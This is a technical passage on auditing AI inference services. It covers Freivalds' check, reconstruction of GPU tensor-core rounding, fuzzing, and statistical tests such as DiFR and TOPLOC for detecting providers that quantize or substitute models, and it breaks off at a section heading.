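An auditor who can't establish that a program is right for every input can still check each answer as it arrives. Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan set out the general idea in *Designing Programs That Check Their Work* (1989). A result checker takes a program, an input and the program's output. If the program is correct on all inputs, the checker accepts with high probability. If this output is wrong, the checker rejects with high probability. If this output is right but the program fails on other inputs, the checker may do either. The checker should also be faster than recomputing the answer, since otherwise the auditor could just recompute it.

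Rūsiņš Freivalds had already found such a check for matrix multiplication in the 1970s. For two *n* × *n* matrices *A* and *B*, it works as follows:

1. The library returns a matrix *C*, supposedly the product *AB*.
2. The auditor then draws a vector *r* of *n* entries, each 0 or 1 with equal probability.
3. The auditor computes *Br* and multiplies the result by *A*, which gives *A*(*Br*).
4. The auditor computes *Cr* and compares it with *A*(*Br*). If they differ, *C* is wrong.

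When *C* is right, the two vectors always agree. When *C* is wrong, the difference *D* = *AB* − *C* has at least one non-zero entry, say in row *i* and column *j*. Entry *i* of *Dr* equals *D<sub>ij</sub>r<sub>j</sub>* plus terms that don't involve *r<sub>j</sub>*. Changing *r<sub>j</sub>* from 0 to 1 changes this sum, so the sum can be zero for at most one of the two values. Each trial therefore misses the error with probability at most one half, and twenty independent trials all miss it with probability at most 1 in 1,048,576.

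Each trial takes three multiplications of a matrix by a vector, or about 3*n*² steps, while the usual method of multiplying two *n* × *n* matrices takes *n*³. When *n* is 4,096, twenty trials take about 1.5 per cent as many steps as the full multiplication.

For a small example, let *A* have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and *B* the rows (51, 60) and (70, 80). The product has the rows (191, 220) and (433, 500). Suppose the library returns 510 in place of 500. There are four possible vectors:

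| *r* | *A*(*Br*) | *Cr* | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | Missed |
| (1, 0) | (191, 433) | (191, 433) | Missed |
| (0, 1) | (220, 500) | (220, 510) | Caught |
| (1, 1) | (411, 933) | (411, 943) | Caught |

The vector has to be random and unknown to the library beforehand. If the auditor always used (1, 1), a library could add 10 to one entry of a row, subtract 10 from the other, and pass every time.

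Rounding weakens the guarantee. Suppose the library stores *C* in bf16, which can't represent 433 and rounds it to 432. With *r* = (1, 0), the auditor gets 433 from one calculation and 432 from the other, and an exact comparison rejects a correct library. The auditor therefore has to allow a difference of 2, because each of the two entries in the second row can be off by 1. But a library that returns 502 in place of 500 then passes for all four vectors, however many trials the auditor runs. The error of 10 is still caught half the time. In general, a trial has at least an even chance of catching an error in one entry only if the error is more than twice the allowance.

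The problem gets worse as the matrix gets larger. Suppose a row has 4,096 entries, all close to some value *v*. In the worst case, bf16 rounding errors in the row add up to about 16*v*, so an auditor who allowed for that much error could miss an entry that the library had replaced with zero. If the errors are independent and average out, their sum is typically only about 0.1*v*, and a much smaller allowance would catch the missing entry. The auditor then relies on an assumption about rounding, as Shi's tolerance tool does by default. It helps if the auditor can get the library's 32-bit results before they are rounded to bf16. For quantized models that multiply integers, the original guarantee holds in full as long as the sums don't overflow.

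The saving also depends on both matrices being large. When a model decodes a single request, *A* has only one row, and computing *Br* takes as much computation as the original multiplication. An auditor could compute *Br* once for each weight matrix and reuse it, but would then have to keep *r* secret.

A hidden state or rare trigger in the library can't make a wrong product pass the check more often than these probabilities allow, because the argument doesn't depend on how the library works. Unchecked products can still be wrong, and so can anything other than *C*. For example, Vu and Tan's kernel that wrote 4,032 values past the end of a correct output could pass. The contract in the assume-guarantee example also required the library to change no other memory, which Freivalds' test doesn't check.

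### Working out how a GPU adds

An auditor who knew exactly how the chip rounds could drop the allowance for rounding. NVIDIA and AMD don't publish the exact arithmetic of their matrix multiplication circuits, which NVIDIA calls tensor cores and AMD calls matrix cores. *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores* (Khattak and Mikaitis, 2025) and *MMA-Sim* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reconstruct that arithmetic from the circuits' inputs and outputs.

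Each output of such an instruction is a sum *c* + *a*<sub>1</sub>*b*<sub>1</sub> + *a*<sub>2</sub>*b*<sub>2</sub> + …, where *c* is usually the running total from earlier instructions. Xie and colleagues found the order of the additions by setting one product to a huge number, another to its negative, and all other terms to the same small number. Suppose there are four products, the first two are 2<sup>30</sup> and −2<sup>30</sup>, and the other two and *c* are 1. Any 1 that the circuit adds to 2<sup>30</sup> disappears in the rounding, so the output is the number of ones added after the large numbers have cancelled:

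- If the circuit starts with *c* and adds one product at a time, it loses *c*, and the output is 2.
- If it adds the products in pairs and then adds *c*, it keeps all three ones, and the output is 3.
- If it adds everything at once, it loses all three, and the output is 0.

Moving the large pair to other positions reveals the whole order of addition. Most tensor core instructions turned out to add a group of terms at once. The circuit finds the largest exponent in the group, shifts every term to match it, drops the digits that no longer fit, and adds what remains as whole numbers.

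The next unknown is how many digits the circuit keeps after the shift. Xie and colleagues added −1, 1 and a small number ε. The exact sum is ε, so they kept halving ε until the output no longer matched it. To find the rounding rule, they built positive and negative sums a quarter and three quarters of the way from one representable number to the next one further from zero. A circuit that truncates moves all four sums towards zero, while one that rounds to the nearest number moves the three-quarter cases away from zero. Khattak and Mikaitis showed in *Generalized Methodology for Determining Numerical Features of Hardware Floating-Point Matrix Multipliers* (2025) that the tests can depend on one another, so a wrong conclusion about one feature can make the test for the next unreliable.

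Targeted tests like these can find only features that someone has thought of. Khattak and Mikaitis therefore built a software model from the test results and compared it with the real chips on random inputs. They found that when NVIDIA's V100 added a product of 2.25 to two products of 2<sup>−23</sup> each, the sum depended on which inputs had produced the 2.25. The chip returned the exact answer, 2.25 + 2<sup>−22</sup>, when the inputs were 1.5 and 1.5, but returned 2.25 when they were 1 and 2.25.

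This happens because the circuit takes a product's exponent from its two inputs and doesn't adjust it afterwards. Both factors in 1.5 × 1.5 have exponent 0, so the product does too, even though it is larger than 2. The number 2.25 has exponent 1, which shifts the small products one place further and off the end. Khattak and Mikaitis simulated three earlier models of the V100 that lacked this behaviour, one of them based on their own targeted tests alone. The models' results differed from the chip's on 22.5, 45 and 55.4 per cent of random inputs between −128 and 128.

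### A rule that random tests nearly missed

The corrected V100 model matched the chip on every test, but the models of newer chips were still wrong in one case. Ivan Komarov, a user of the software, reported on GitHub a mismatch that arose when *c* was zero and all the products were extremely small. In that case, the A100 aligns the terms to a minimum exponent of −132, even if the largest product's exponent is smaller. On the H100 the minimum is −133.

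Khattak and Mikaitis later measured how often a model without this rule gives wrong results. Out of 100,000 random inputs of the relevant size with *c* at zero, it disagreed with the A100 on six (0.006 per cent) and with the H100 on two (0.002 per cent). On another set of tiny inputs, with *c* not fixed at zero, it agreed with both chips every time. When the University of Leeds announced version 0.2 of the software, it reported exact matches in all tested scenarios and published 5,000 random inputs as a sample. Even if all 5,000 had come from the range where the H100 mismatch occurs, there would have been about a 90 per cent chance that none of them triggered it.

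After adding the rule, Khattak and Mikaitis found no further mismatch on 11 GPUs. They tested ten million inputs from each of several ranges, another hundred million in bf16 on some chips, and a list of special cases. If ten million independent inputs from one range produce no mismatch, an auditor can be 95 per cent confident that the true mismatch rate in that range is below about 3 in ten million. This bound does not cover other ranges, and 16 pairs of 8-bit numbers alone allow about 10<sup>77</sup> inputs. Khattak and Mikaitis argue that sampling is enough because the circuits are simple and truncation removes many special cases. That is plausible for an honestly designed chip, but the circuits were just as simple before Komarov's report, when the rule was still missing.

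Xie and colleagues tested each instruction on over a million sets of random inputs and found no differences except in the internal bits of some NaNs. But their 2025 description of the tensor core algorithm doesn't mention a fixed exponent for tiny products. Their program may handle this case anyway, but random inputs would rarely test it, since a random 32-bit *c* is zero only about once in two billion draws.

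The two teams otherwise agree closely. Khattak and Mikaitis report these figures:

| GPU | Products added at once, 16-bit inputs | Fractional binary digits kept, 16-bit inputs | Fractional binary digits kept, 8-bit inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 4 | 23 | Not supported |
| A100 | 8 | 24 | Not supported |
| L40S | 8 | 24 | 13 |
| H100 | 16 | 25 | 13 |
| B200 | 16 | 25 | 25 |

Xie and colleagues found the same numbers of digits for these chip generations. That agreement is better evidence than either team would get from testing another million random inputs, although both teams looked for similar features.

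With only 13 digits, a product can be lost entirely if it is about 8,000 times smaller than the largest term in its group. According to Xie and colleagues, the Chinese company DeepSeek had reported that this limit in chips of the H100's generation degraded the training of its models. The H100 figure in the table applies only to the chip's native 8-bit instruction. Another instruction for the same multiplication first converts the inputs to 16 bits and uses the more precise circuit. A provider can therefore change the precision without changing the number format or the chip.

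AMD's circuits differ more from one generation to the next. *Accurate Models of AMD Matrix Cores* (2026) models the oldest of three generations as correctly rounded, the next as adding products in pairs, and the newest as lining up the products as NVIDIA's circuits do. The newest generation, CDNA3, also rounds some values down instead of towards zero, which can change the result for negative numbers. Xie and colleagues show that its 16-bit instruction returns −0.25 for 2048 × 2048 − 2048 × 2048 − 0.000001. This error is large for such a simple sum, but AMD has published no specification to check it against.

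An auditor can use a model built by probing a chip in a proof that holds only if the chip behaves as the model describes, or give the model to a solver that systematically searches for problematic inputs. Valpey and colleagues (2025) built such formal models to compare two algorithms that run on tensor cores, and found that the newer one, designed to be more accurate, was less accurate for certain inputs.

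Each model built by probing covers one instruction. Khattak and Mikaitis's software isn't designed to reproduce how a library such as cuBLAS combines many instructions. Cankaya, whose emulator of whole AI models builds on this work, found that cuBLAS on the H100 sometimes used nvjet, a family of proprietary kernels that nobody had yet probed this way. The models built by probing also assume that an instruction's output depends only on its inputs. A chip that gave wrong results only after a particular earlier instruction, or only on one secret combination of inputs, would almost certainly pass all the random tests.

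### Random programs and related runs

Auditors can test a closed compiler by giving it large numbers of random programs, a practice called fuzzing. It is hard to know what each compiled program should do, so Csmith, a tool from the University of Utah, compiles each random C program it generates with several compilers and checks whether the results differ. In 2011 its developers reported that it had found more than 325 previously unknown bugs in three years. NNSmith (2023) does something similar with random neural networks and found 72 new bugs in four systems that compile or run such networks, including NVIDIA's closed TensorRT.

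In metamorphic testing, the tester runs the same component on two inputs whose outputs should be related in a known way, so the tester doesn't need a second compiler or a reference. Alastair Donaldson and colleagues (2017) used this approach on the compilers inside graphics drivers, many of which are closed-source. They added code to graphics programs that should have left the picture unchanged, and found more than 60 bugs across 17 combinations of GPU and driver, with at least one in each.

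The same idea works on an inference engine. Cankaya kept one request and the batch size fixed while changing the other requests in the batch, and the first request's results stayed bit-for-bit identical. This is good evidence that the other requests don't affect the first under the conditions tried. But Cankaya compared only the first request's results, so the imaginary engine Y, which gives the seventh request the sixth one's scores, would have passed.

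The relation that a metamorphic test expects also has to be true. Fasi, Higham and colleagues (2021), in *Numerical behavior of NVIDIA tensor cores*, found that when a circuit adds several terms at once, raising one of them can lower the total. In the V100 model above, adding 1 − 2<sup>−24</sup> and three products of 2<sup>−24</sup> gives 1 + 2<sup>−23</sup>. Raising the first number to 1 also raises the largest exponent, so the three small products are truncated to zero and the total drops to 1. A metamorphic test that assumes the total can't drop would report a fault in a chip that was working as designed.

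Fuzzing and metamorphic testing, like the equivalence checkers, miss mistakes common to both sides of a comparison. For example, a kernel that always reads the wrong weights can satisfy every relation between its own outputs. These tests can also miss faults with rare triggers, because random programs seldom reproduce the exact conditions of a production system. The top-k fault in Claude depended partly on the operations next to the search, so a fuzzer testing only the search could have run for a long time without finding it.

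## Comparing outputs statistically with a trusted reference

Testing a rented chip or a purchased compiler shows how that copy behaves, but not whether a provider's live service works. An auditor who has the model's weights can test the service itself by running the model on a second stack they trust, called a reference implementation, and comparing its replies with the service's. Because of rounding, even two correct stacks occasionally give different replies, so the auditor has to decide how much difference is too much.

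### Two hypotheses and a threshold

Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, a name that stands for "divergence from reference", treat this as a choice between two hypotheses:

- *H*<sub>0</sub>: the provider followed the specification, and all differences from the reference are benign numerical noise.
- *H*<sub>1</sub>: the provider deviated, for example by using other weights, a lower precision or a different temperature.

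The auditor scores each token by how far it departs from the reference, then averages the scores over a sample of tokens. If the average is above a threshold, the auditor rejects *H*<sub>0</sub>.

The auditor has to measure the threshold because there is no theory to derive it from. To do this, the auditor runs the specification on trusted machines, scores those honest outputs in the same way and sees how high the averages go. If ten out of 1,000 honest samples score above 0.01, then a threshold of 0.01 would wrongly flag an honest provider with a similar set-up about 1 per cent of the time.

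The auditor needs to calibrate on a set-up similar to the provider's, because an auditor who calibrates on one type of GPU may wrongly accuse an honest provider that uses another. Pooling honest runs from several GPUs and serving programs avoids this, but it raises the threshold, so small faults no longer exceed it. Karvonen and colleagues also suggest a shortcut for everyday use, which is to make one small deliberate change to the reference, such as storing the key-value cache in 8 bits, and tolerate any divergence smaller than the one this change causes.

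A score below the threshold shows that any deviation was too small to detect in a sample of that size, but it doesn't prove *H*<sub>0</sub>.

### Token-DiFR

Token-DiFR scores only the tokens of the reply. It gets most of its power from the random seed, which the provider and the auditor both know.

1. The provider generates a reply in the usual way from the agreed seed. vLLM already lets a customer set a seed for each request.
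2. The auditor runs the prompt and the provider's whole reply through the reference in one pass, which gives the reference's logits at every position. This is prefill, which often processes tokens three to five times as fast as decoding. Because the auditor follows the provider's text, one early disagreement doesn't make all the later tokens differ.
3. The auditor uses the seed to recreate the random numbers that the provider should have drawn.
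4. At each position, the auditor works out which token the reference would have picked and how far the provider's token fell short of it.
5. The auditor averages these shortfalls over many tokens.

Steps 3 and 4 depend on how the engine samples. vLLM and most other modern engines use the Gumbel-Max trick. For each token *i* in the vocabulary, the engine draws a random number *g<sub>i</sub>* from the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve. It adds *T* × *g<sub>i</sub>* to the logit *z<sub>i</sub>*, where *T* is the temperature, and picks the token with the highest total. This selects each token with exactly the probability that the softmax gives it.

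If *a* is the token that the auditor's totals favour and *c* is the token that the provider claims to have drawn, the score is

δ = (*z<sub>a</sub>* + *T* × *g<sub>a</sub>*) − (*z<sub>c</sub>* + *T* × *g<sub>c</sub>*).

The score is zero when the two tokens are the same and positive otherwise. If the specification discards unlikely tokens before sampling and the claimed token is among those discarded, the score would be infinite, so the auditor caps all scores. In some of the experiments, a well-chosen cap cut the number of tokens needed by more than a factor of five.

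Suppose the vocabulary has three tokens, A, B and C, and a reply is three tokens long. For simplicity, the reference's logits for A, B and C are 2.0, 1.5 and 0 at every position, and the temperature is 1. One provider returns A, B, B, and another returns A, B, A.

| Position | Noise for A, B, C | Totals for A, B, C | Auditor's token | Score for A, B, B | Score for A, B, A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
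| 1 | 0.30, −0.40, 1.10 | 2.30, 1.10, 1.10 | A | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.10, 0.59, −0.50 | 2.10, 2.09, −0.50 | A | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 3 | −0.20, 1.40, 0.60 | 1.80, 2.90, 0.60 | B | 0 | 1.10 |

At position 2, both providers disagree with the auditor, but A and B were so nearly tied that a tiny rounding difference could have reversed them. At position 3, rounding can't plausibly explain the second provider's shortfall of 1.10. The average shortfall is about 0.003 for the first provider and 0.37 for the second.

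Without the seed, the second reply would look normal, because token A has a probability of 57 per cent at every position and could plausibly appear at position 3. A verifier who knows the noise can identify the only token an honest provider should have returned there, unless two tokens nearly tie.

At temperature 0 the noise has no effect, so the auditor needs no seed and only checks whether the provider picked the token with the highest logit. Anyone with the weights can run this check on a public service today, but it covers only requests at temperature 0. At other temperatures, the auditor needs the seed and has to know how the provider turns it into noise.

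Engines that sample in other ways need a different score. Hugging Face's library, for example, draws one number between 0 and 1 and picks the token whose slice of the probability range contains it. The auditor therefore measures how close the draw came to the claimed token's slice. Karvonen and colleagues haven't tested speculative decoding, but they propose checking it by having the server record whether each token was an accepted draft, a replacement or an extra token at the end of an accepted run.

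### Activation-DiFR

When the provider and the auditor pick the same token, Token-DiFR scores it zero, even if their calculations were quite different. Activation-DiFR avoids losing this information by comparing activations, but the provider has to modify its software to record them.

A model's activations at one position typically consist of 4,096 numbers or more. The provider shrinks them by multiplying them by a random matrix with a few rows, perhaps eight, and sends the result as a fingerprint. The auditor runs the same text through the reference, applies the same matrix and measures the distance between the two fingerprints. The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma shows that such random projections roughly preserve relative distances, so activations that are far apart usually have fingerprints that are far apart.

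Suppose the provider's activations are (1.0, 2.0, 0.5, −1.0) and the auditor's are (1.0, 2.1, 0.5, −1.1). A matrix whose only row is (½, ½, −½, ½) maps both to 0.75, which hides the difference. Adding a second row, (½, −½, ½, ½), gives −0.75 for the provider and −0.85 for the auditor, a difference of 0.1. As with the random vector in Freivalds' check, one random projection can miss a difference by chance, and using more projections makes this less likely.

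Activation-DiFR needs a shared seed for the matrix but not for sampling. It can't check the sampling, because matching fingerprints show only that the right model processed the text, which could have been produced another way. A provider that ran a cheaper model to save money would still have to run the right one to produce the fingerprints, which would remove the saving.

An earlier method, TOPLOC, also sends a summary of the activations. According to Karvonen and colleagues, who developed the rival Activation-DiFR, TOPLOC records the positions and values of the 128 largest numbers in the final hidden layer and encodes them as a polynomial. They report that its single threshold for all models misses small deviations such as quantization. They also compared the two fingerprints with thresholds fitted to each case, using the 8-bit key-value cache as the fault. For nearly perfect detection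 on Llama 3.1 8B, Activation-DiFR needed 0.31 bytes per token and TOPLOC needed 0.63. On a harder case with different GPUs, Activation-DiFR needed 7.25 bytes per token and TOPLOC needed 32.

### Results on three models

Karvonen and colleagues tested both methods on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B. The last of these is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only a few of many sub-networks. They ran each model in nine configurations, with 2,000 chat prompts and replies of up to 512 tokens:

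- the reference, which was vLLM on one H200 GPU with bf16 weights and a temperature of 1
- four honest variants: vLLM on four H200s, on one A100 and on four A100s, and Hugging Face's library on one H200
- four faulty versions: 4-bit weights, an 8-bit key-value cache, a temperature of 1.1, and the wrong seed.

They report that over 98 per cent of tokens match exactly between provider and auditor. Their detailed figures support this for the two smaller models, which matched on about 99 per cent of tokens in every honest configuration. Qwen3-30B-A3B matched on 99.9 per cent when the hardware and software were identical, but on only 97 per cent on a single A100 and 95 per cent with Hugging Face's library. It still matched on 93 per cent with 4-bit weights, so the auditor can learn little from one reply and has to average over many tokens.

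They measure detection by the AUC, the probability that a faulty sample scores higher than an honest one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. They also report a stricter version that considers only thresholds with a false-alarm rate below 1 per cent, again scaled so that guessing gives 0.5. The results for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three models, include these:

| Fault | Method | Tokens | AUC | AUC with under 1% false alarms |
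|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit weights | Token-DiFR | 300 | 0.9993 | 0.977 |
| 4-bit weights | Token-DiFR | 1,000 | 1.0000 | 1.0000 |
| 8-bit key-value cache | Token-DiFR | 1,000 | 0.979 | 0.718 |
| 8-bit key-value cache | Token-DiFR | 10,000 | 1.0000 | 1.0000 |
| Temperature 1.1 | Token-DiFR | 10,000 | 0.769 | 0.498 |
| 4-bit weights | Activation-DiFR | 2 | 0.9997 | 0.985 |
| 4-bit weights | Activation-DiFR | 4 | 1.0000 | 1.0000 |
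| 8-bit key-value cache | Activation-DiFR | 16 | 1.0000 | 0.998 |

The headline claims are based on the ordinary AUC: Token-DiFR detects 4-bit weights within 300 tokens, and Activation-DiFR does so within two. An auditor who must avoid false accusations should use the stricter column and allow for somewhat more tokens, though 1,000 tokens is still only a few pages of text.

The ordinary AUC can also mislead. Activation-DiFR should be unable to detect a wrong sampling seed, because the seed doesn't change how the model processes a given text. But its ordinary AUC for that fault was about 0.87 at eight tokens, while the stricter version was 0.51, close to guessing. Karvonen and colleagues warn that their design can produce such effects. The honest pool mixes several hardware set-ups while each faulty run used only one, so a classifier can partly learn to recognise the hardware.

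Karvonen and colleagues simulated a bug in the sampling code by making the sampler ignore the probabilities for 1 per cent of tokens and choose at random among the top 2 or the top 32. Token-DiFR detected both versions on Llama 3.1 8B from modest samples. On Qwen3-30B-A3B with pooled hardware, averaging the scores failed to detect the top-2 version, because the many small errors diluted the few large ones. Using only the very largest scores separated the faulty samples perfectly at 10,000 tokens.

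### When honest stacks disagree

The standard Token-DiFR test failed to detect the temperature change and the top-2 sampling bug only when Karvonen and colleagues pooled results from different hardware. When the auditor used the same GPU type, number of GPUs and serving program as the provider, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect even the smallest faults on all three models.

The honest Hugging Face run of Qwen3-30B-A3B is harder to dismiss. Its average score was 0.06, slightly higher than the 0.05 for the model with 4-bit weights. These averages leave out tokens that the reference would have discarded before sampling, which were almost five times as common with 4-bit weights (1.1 per cent against 0.24 per cent). This may be why Karvonen and colleagues could still detect 4-bit weights after adding the Hugging Face run to the honest pool. But they could no longer reliably detect the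 8-bit cache.

They left the Hugging Face run out of their main results for this model because they considered its divergence, which was comparable to the effect of an 8-bit cache, too large to count as noise. That choice is defensible, but it means the main results assume that provider and auditor both use vLLM. The researchers couldn't tell whether the divergence came from the mixture-of-experts design or from details of the two programs. If the specification names only the weights and the precision, a provider that uses Hugging Face's library complies with it, but an auditor who calibrated only on vLLM might still accuse the provider of cheating.

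The same problem arose in a small audit in November 2025, when Karvonen and colleagues sent 2,000 greedy requests to each of five public hosts of Llama 3.1 8B and compared the scores with those of their own bf16, 8-bit and 4-bit versions. Groq scored between bf16 and the 8-bit cache, in line with its advertised precision. SiliconFlow scored close to the 8-bit model it advertised. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra diverged more. Cerebras and DeepInfra were using an older chat template with a different system prompt, which probably explains much of their divergence. Karvonen and colleagues therefore treat high scores as evidence of a different specification, not of a worse service.

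### Tests that need less access

Some older tests need neither a shared seed nor activations. The simplest is cross-entropy, the average of −ln *p* over the reply, where *p* is the probability that the reference gives each of the provider's tokens. In the three-token example, the honest reply has a cross-entropy of 0.89 and the faulty one 0.72, so the faulty reply looks more typical of the model. The measure works better over many tokens, but Karvonen and colleagues estimate that it needs five to ten times as many samples as Token-DiFR to detect faults such as quantization. It also varies with the subject, since a list of consecutive numbers is far more predictable than a list of random ones. However, on Qwen3-30B-A3B with pooled hardware, cross-entropy detected the temperature change that the average Token-DiFR score missed.

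The rank-based uniformity test, from Zhu and colleagues, draws one reply per prompt from the service and usually 100 from a local copy of the model. It then ranks the service's reply among the local ones by the probability the local model assigns to its tokens. If all the replies to a prompt come from the same distribution, every rank is equally likely, so the ranks from many prompts should be evenly spread. Karvonen and colleagues note that, according to its developers, the test can't reliably distinguish 8-bit models from the originals.

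Model equality testing, from Gao and colleagues, needs the least access. It collects replies *x* from the trusted source and *y* from the service, and defines a similarity *k*, such as the number of positions at which two replies have the same token. It then computes

average *k*(*x*, *x′*) + average *k*(*y*, *y′*) − 2 × average *k*(*x*, *y*).

If both sources have the same distribution, replies from different sources are on average as similar as replies from the same source, and the result is close to zero.

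| Method | View of the provider | What the auditor needs | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token-DiFR | Reply, seed and sampling method | Weights, one pass per reply | Small faults when hardware differs |
| Activation-DiFR | Reply and activation fingerprints | Weights, one pass per reply | Sampling |
| TOPLOC | Reply and activation fingerprints | Weights, one pass per reply | Sampling |
| Cross-entropy | Reply | Weights, one pass per reply | Needs larger samples |
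| Rank-based test | Reply | Weights, about 100 local replies per prompt | 8-bit quantization |
| Model equality testing | Replies | Replies from a trusted source | Small changes in precision |

If an auditor checks only one summary statistic, a provider that knows which one can often match it while still deviating from the specification. Different accidental faults also show up in different statistics. Karvonen and colleagues therefore recommend running several tests, which takes little extra work once the auditor has the logits.

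### Comparing hosts of Kimi K2

If a trusted service exists, an auditor can compare other hosts' outputs with that service's without running the model. Moonshot AI did this for Kimi K2 because, according to its *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* (2025), customers had no easy way to check how hosts differed.

EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*, the documentation for an adapted version of the test, describes the procedure. The test sends a host 2,000 prompts, most of them conversations in which the model may call a tool, and records whether it does. It then compares each decision with the one that Moonshot's own service made. Precision is the share of the host's tool calls that Moonshot's service also made, recall is the share of Moonshot's calls that the host also made, and the main score, F1, is

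F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

EvalScope gives a rough pass mark of 0.73 for the Kimi K2 Thinking model. The pass mark is presumably so far below 1 because both services sample at random, so even a perfect copy would sometimes decide differently. Karvonen and colleagues cite similarity scores of only 61 to 72 per cent for some hosts of Kimi K2.

Scores like these are grounds for investigation, but they don't show that a host cut corners. In the vLLM episode described earlier, the engineer ran the genuine weights, yet formatting faults still made most of the tool calls fail. After the repairs, precision was 82 per cent, recall 85 per cent and F1 about 84 per cent, on an earlier version of the model. About 24 per cent of the tool calls still failed validation, often because the model called a tool that the current request didn't offer. According to vLLM, Moonshot's own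 service prevents this with a component called the Enforcer, which restricts the model to the tools on offer. vLLM had no such component. A host could therefore run the published weights exactly as specified and still do worse than the reference, because the reference included software that Moonshot hadn't released with the model.

Moonshot has since added other checks. Kimi describes a set of six, the first of which tests whether the host enforces the required sampling settings. A maths contest with very long answers is meant to expose cache faults and quantization damage that shorter tests miss. The full set takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each.

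### The case against software-only tests

Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, are much more pessimistic than Karvonen and colleagues. They tried to detect substituted models using the access an ordinary customer has, and found that most tests failed when the substitute was a quantized version of the right model.

They trained text classifiers to distinguish the replies of four models from those of their 8-bit versions. Accuracy was between 48.7 and 51.7 per cent, about the same as guessing, although earlier work had reached about 98 per cent when the replies came from different models. When asked what they were, the models gave at best their family name and developer. Benchmark scores also differed little between the full-precision and 8-bit versions. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Llama 3 8B scored 62.8 per cent at full precision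 and 62.3 in 8 bits, while Gemma 2 9B scored 71.9 at both precisions.

Model equality testing also did badly. Cai and colleagues used 25 prompts and replies of up to 50 tokens, and set the false-alarm rate at 5 per cent. For the smaller models, the test detected quantization less than 20 per cent of the time and often only about 5 per cent, no better than the false-alarm rate. It worked better on larger models, but detection fell to about the false-alarm rate when a fifth of the replies came from the quantized model and the rest from the genuine one. The test could also wrongly flag a reputable host of the right model, whose outputs could appear quite different from the reference.

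Cai and colleagues got the strongest signal from log-probabilities, but these also varied with the GPU and the serving program. Four of the 11 providers they surveyed in March 2025 didn't return log-probabilities. Cai and colleagues conclude that no software method is both universally applicable and robust against a determined adversary, and they recommend trusted hardware. Their conclusion still allows for tests that work only on some services or only against providers that aren't trying to evade them.

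Cai and colleagues sent 100 greedy requests to public services hosting Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B, and none of the replies exactly matched the one from their local copy. This is compatible with the 99 per cent match per token reported by Karvonen and colleagues. If mismatches are independent, a 500-token reply matches in full with probability 0.99<sup>500</sup>, or about 0.7 per cent. Cai and colleagues compared two separately generated replies, which can diverge after the first mismatch. Token-DiFR instead checks each token against the reference model's prediction from the provider's preceding text, so one mismatch affects the score for only one token.

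The rest of the disagreement is largely about what the auditor has access to. None of the tests that Cai and colleagues tried used a shared sampling seed. Without the seed, an auditor can test only whether the replies are typical of the model, and replies from an 8-bit copy are typical too. An auditor who has the seed and knows the sampling method can check whether each token was the right one. Both papers also found that honest stacks can differ a good deal, and Karvonen and colleagues get their best results by matching the hardware and software to remove that difference.

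A customer of an open-weight model whose host discloses its sampler and hardware can therefore hope for results like those in *DiFR*. A customer of a closed model can't use Token-DiFR, because it requires the weights, and has to rely on the weaker methods that Cai and colleagues tested. The provider can still use Token-DiFR to look for unintentional faults in its own service.

### How many requests to check

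Even a very good test finds only faults that affect the requests it examines. If a fault affects a share *p* of requests, and the test always recognises an affected request, then the probability of finding at least one among *k* independently chosen requests is

*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>.

In its early stage, the routing error in Claude affected about 0.8 per cent of requests to one model. At that rate, an auditor needs to sample *k* = ln 0.05 / ln 0.992, or about 373 requests, for a 95 per cent chance of including an affected one. If a small fraction *p* of requests is affected, the same chance takes roughly 3/*p* requests, however many the service handles in total.

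The requests have to be independent. Claude's follow-up messages tended to stay on one server, so an auditor would have learned far less from 373 messages in one conversation than from 373 separate conversations.

Real tests miss some affected requests. If a test flags an affected request with probability *d*, the auditor must replace *p* in the formula with *p* × *d*. *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a provider that cheats on 10 per cent of requests and a test that catches only 1 per cent of those. The product is 0.1 per cent, so the auditor needs about 3,000 requests, which is still very few for a service that may handle billions a day.

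A detection rate of 1 per cent is realistic for small changes in precision. In a scheme by Guo and colleagues, the provider commits to its logits for each reply so that it can't alter them afterwards. When the auditor selects a request, the provider must use a proof or trusted hardware to show how far those logits are from those the full-precision model would give. For Llama 3 70B, the difference exceeded a set threshold at 0.017 per cent of positions in bf16, 1.7 per cent in 8 bits and 11 per cent when a smaller model replaced it. Across four models and three sets of questions, a test based on such differences flagged between 1.3 and 10.3 per cent of individual 8-bit replies. For the two models that they also tried replacing with a smaller one, the test flagged 42 to 99 per cent of replies.

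False alarms accumulate over many requests, as detections do. A test that wrongly flags 1 per cent of honest replies would have about a 98 per cent chance of flagging at least one of 373. Guo and colleagues therefore set their threshold so high that they estimate fewer than one false alarm per 100,000 requests. They had only a few thousand honest replies, too few to observe such a rate, so they extrapolated it from the most extreme scores. They also tolerate up to three flagged requests in a day of 3,000. If their estimate is right, an honest provider has less than a one in ten million chance of failing on any given day. The cheating provider in their example has at least a 30 per cent chance of failing each day, so it is very unlikely to go a month without failing.

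All these figures hold only if the fault is as common among the audited requests as among other users' requests. Guo and colleagues assume that the provider can't distinguish an auditor from an ordinary user, and they have the auditor reveal itself only after receiving the reply. Even with an honest provider, the two rates can differ by accident. If an auditor tests the imaginary engine Y with one prompt at a time, for example, *p* is zero for those prompts, so *P* is zero for any *k*. The auditor would do better to draw the sample from recorded user requests, because those ran under the real service's conditions.

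## Recomputing outputs bit for bit

A statistical test needs a threshold because the auditor doesn't know exactly which rounding errors an honest stack would make. If the auditor could reproduce those errors, every honest reply would match exactly, and a single wrong bit would count as a mismatch. A provider could no longer hide small changes below the threshold. Whether the auditor can reproduce the errors depends on why two runs of the same request differ.

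### Why two runs differ

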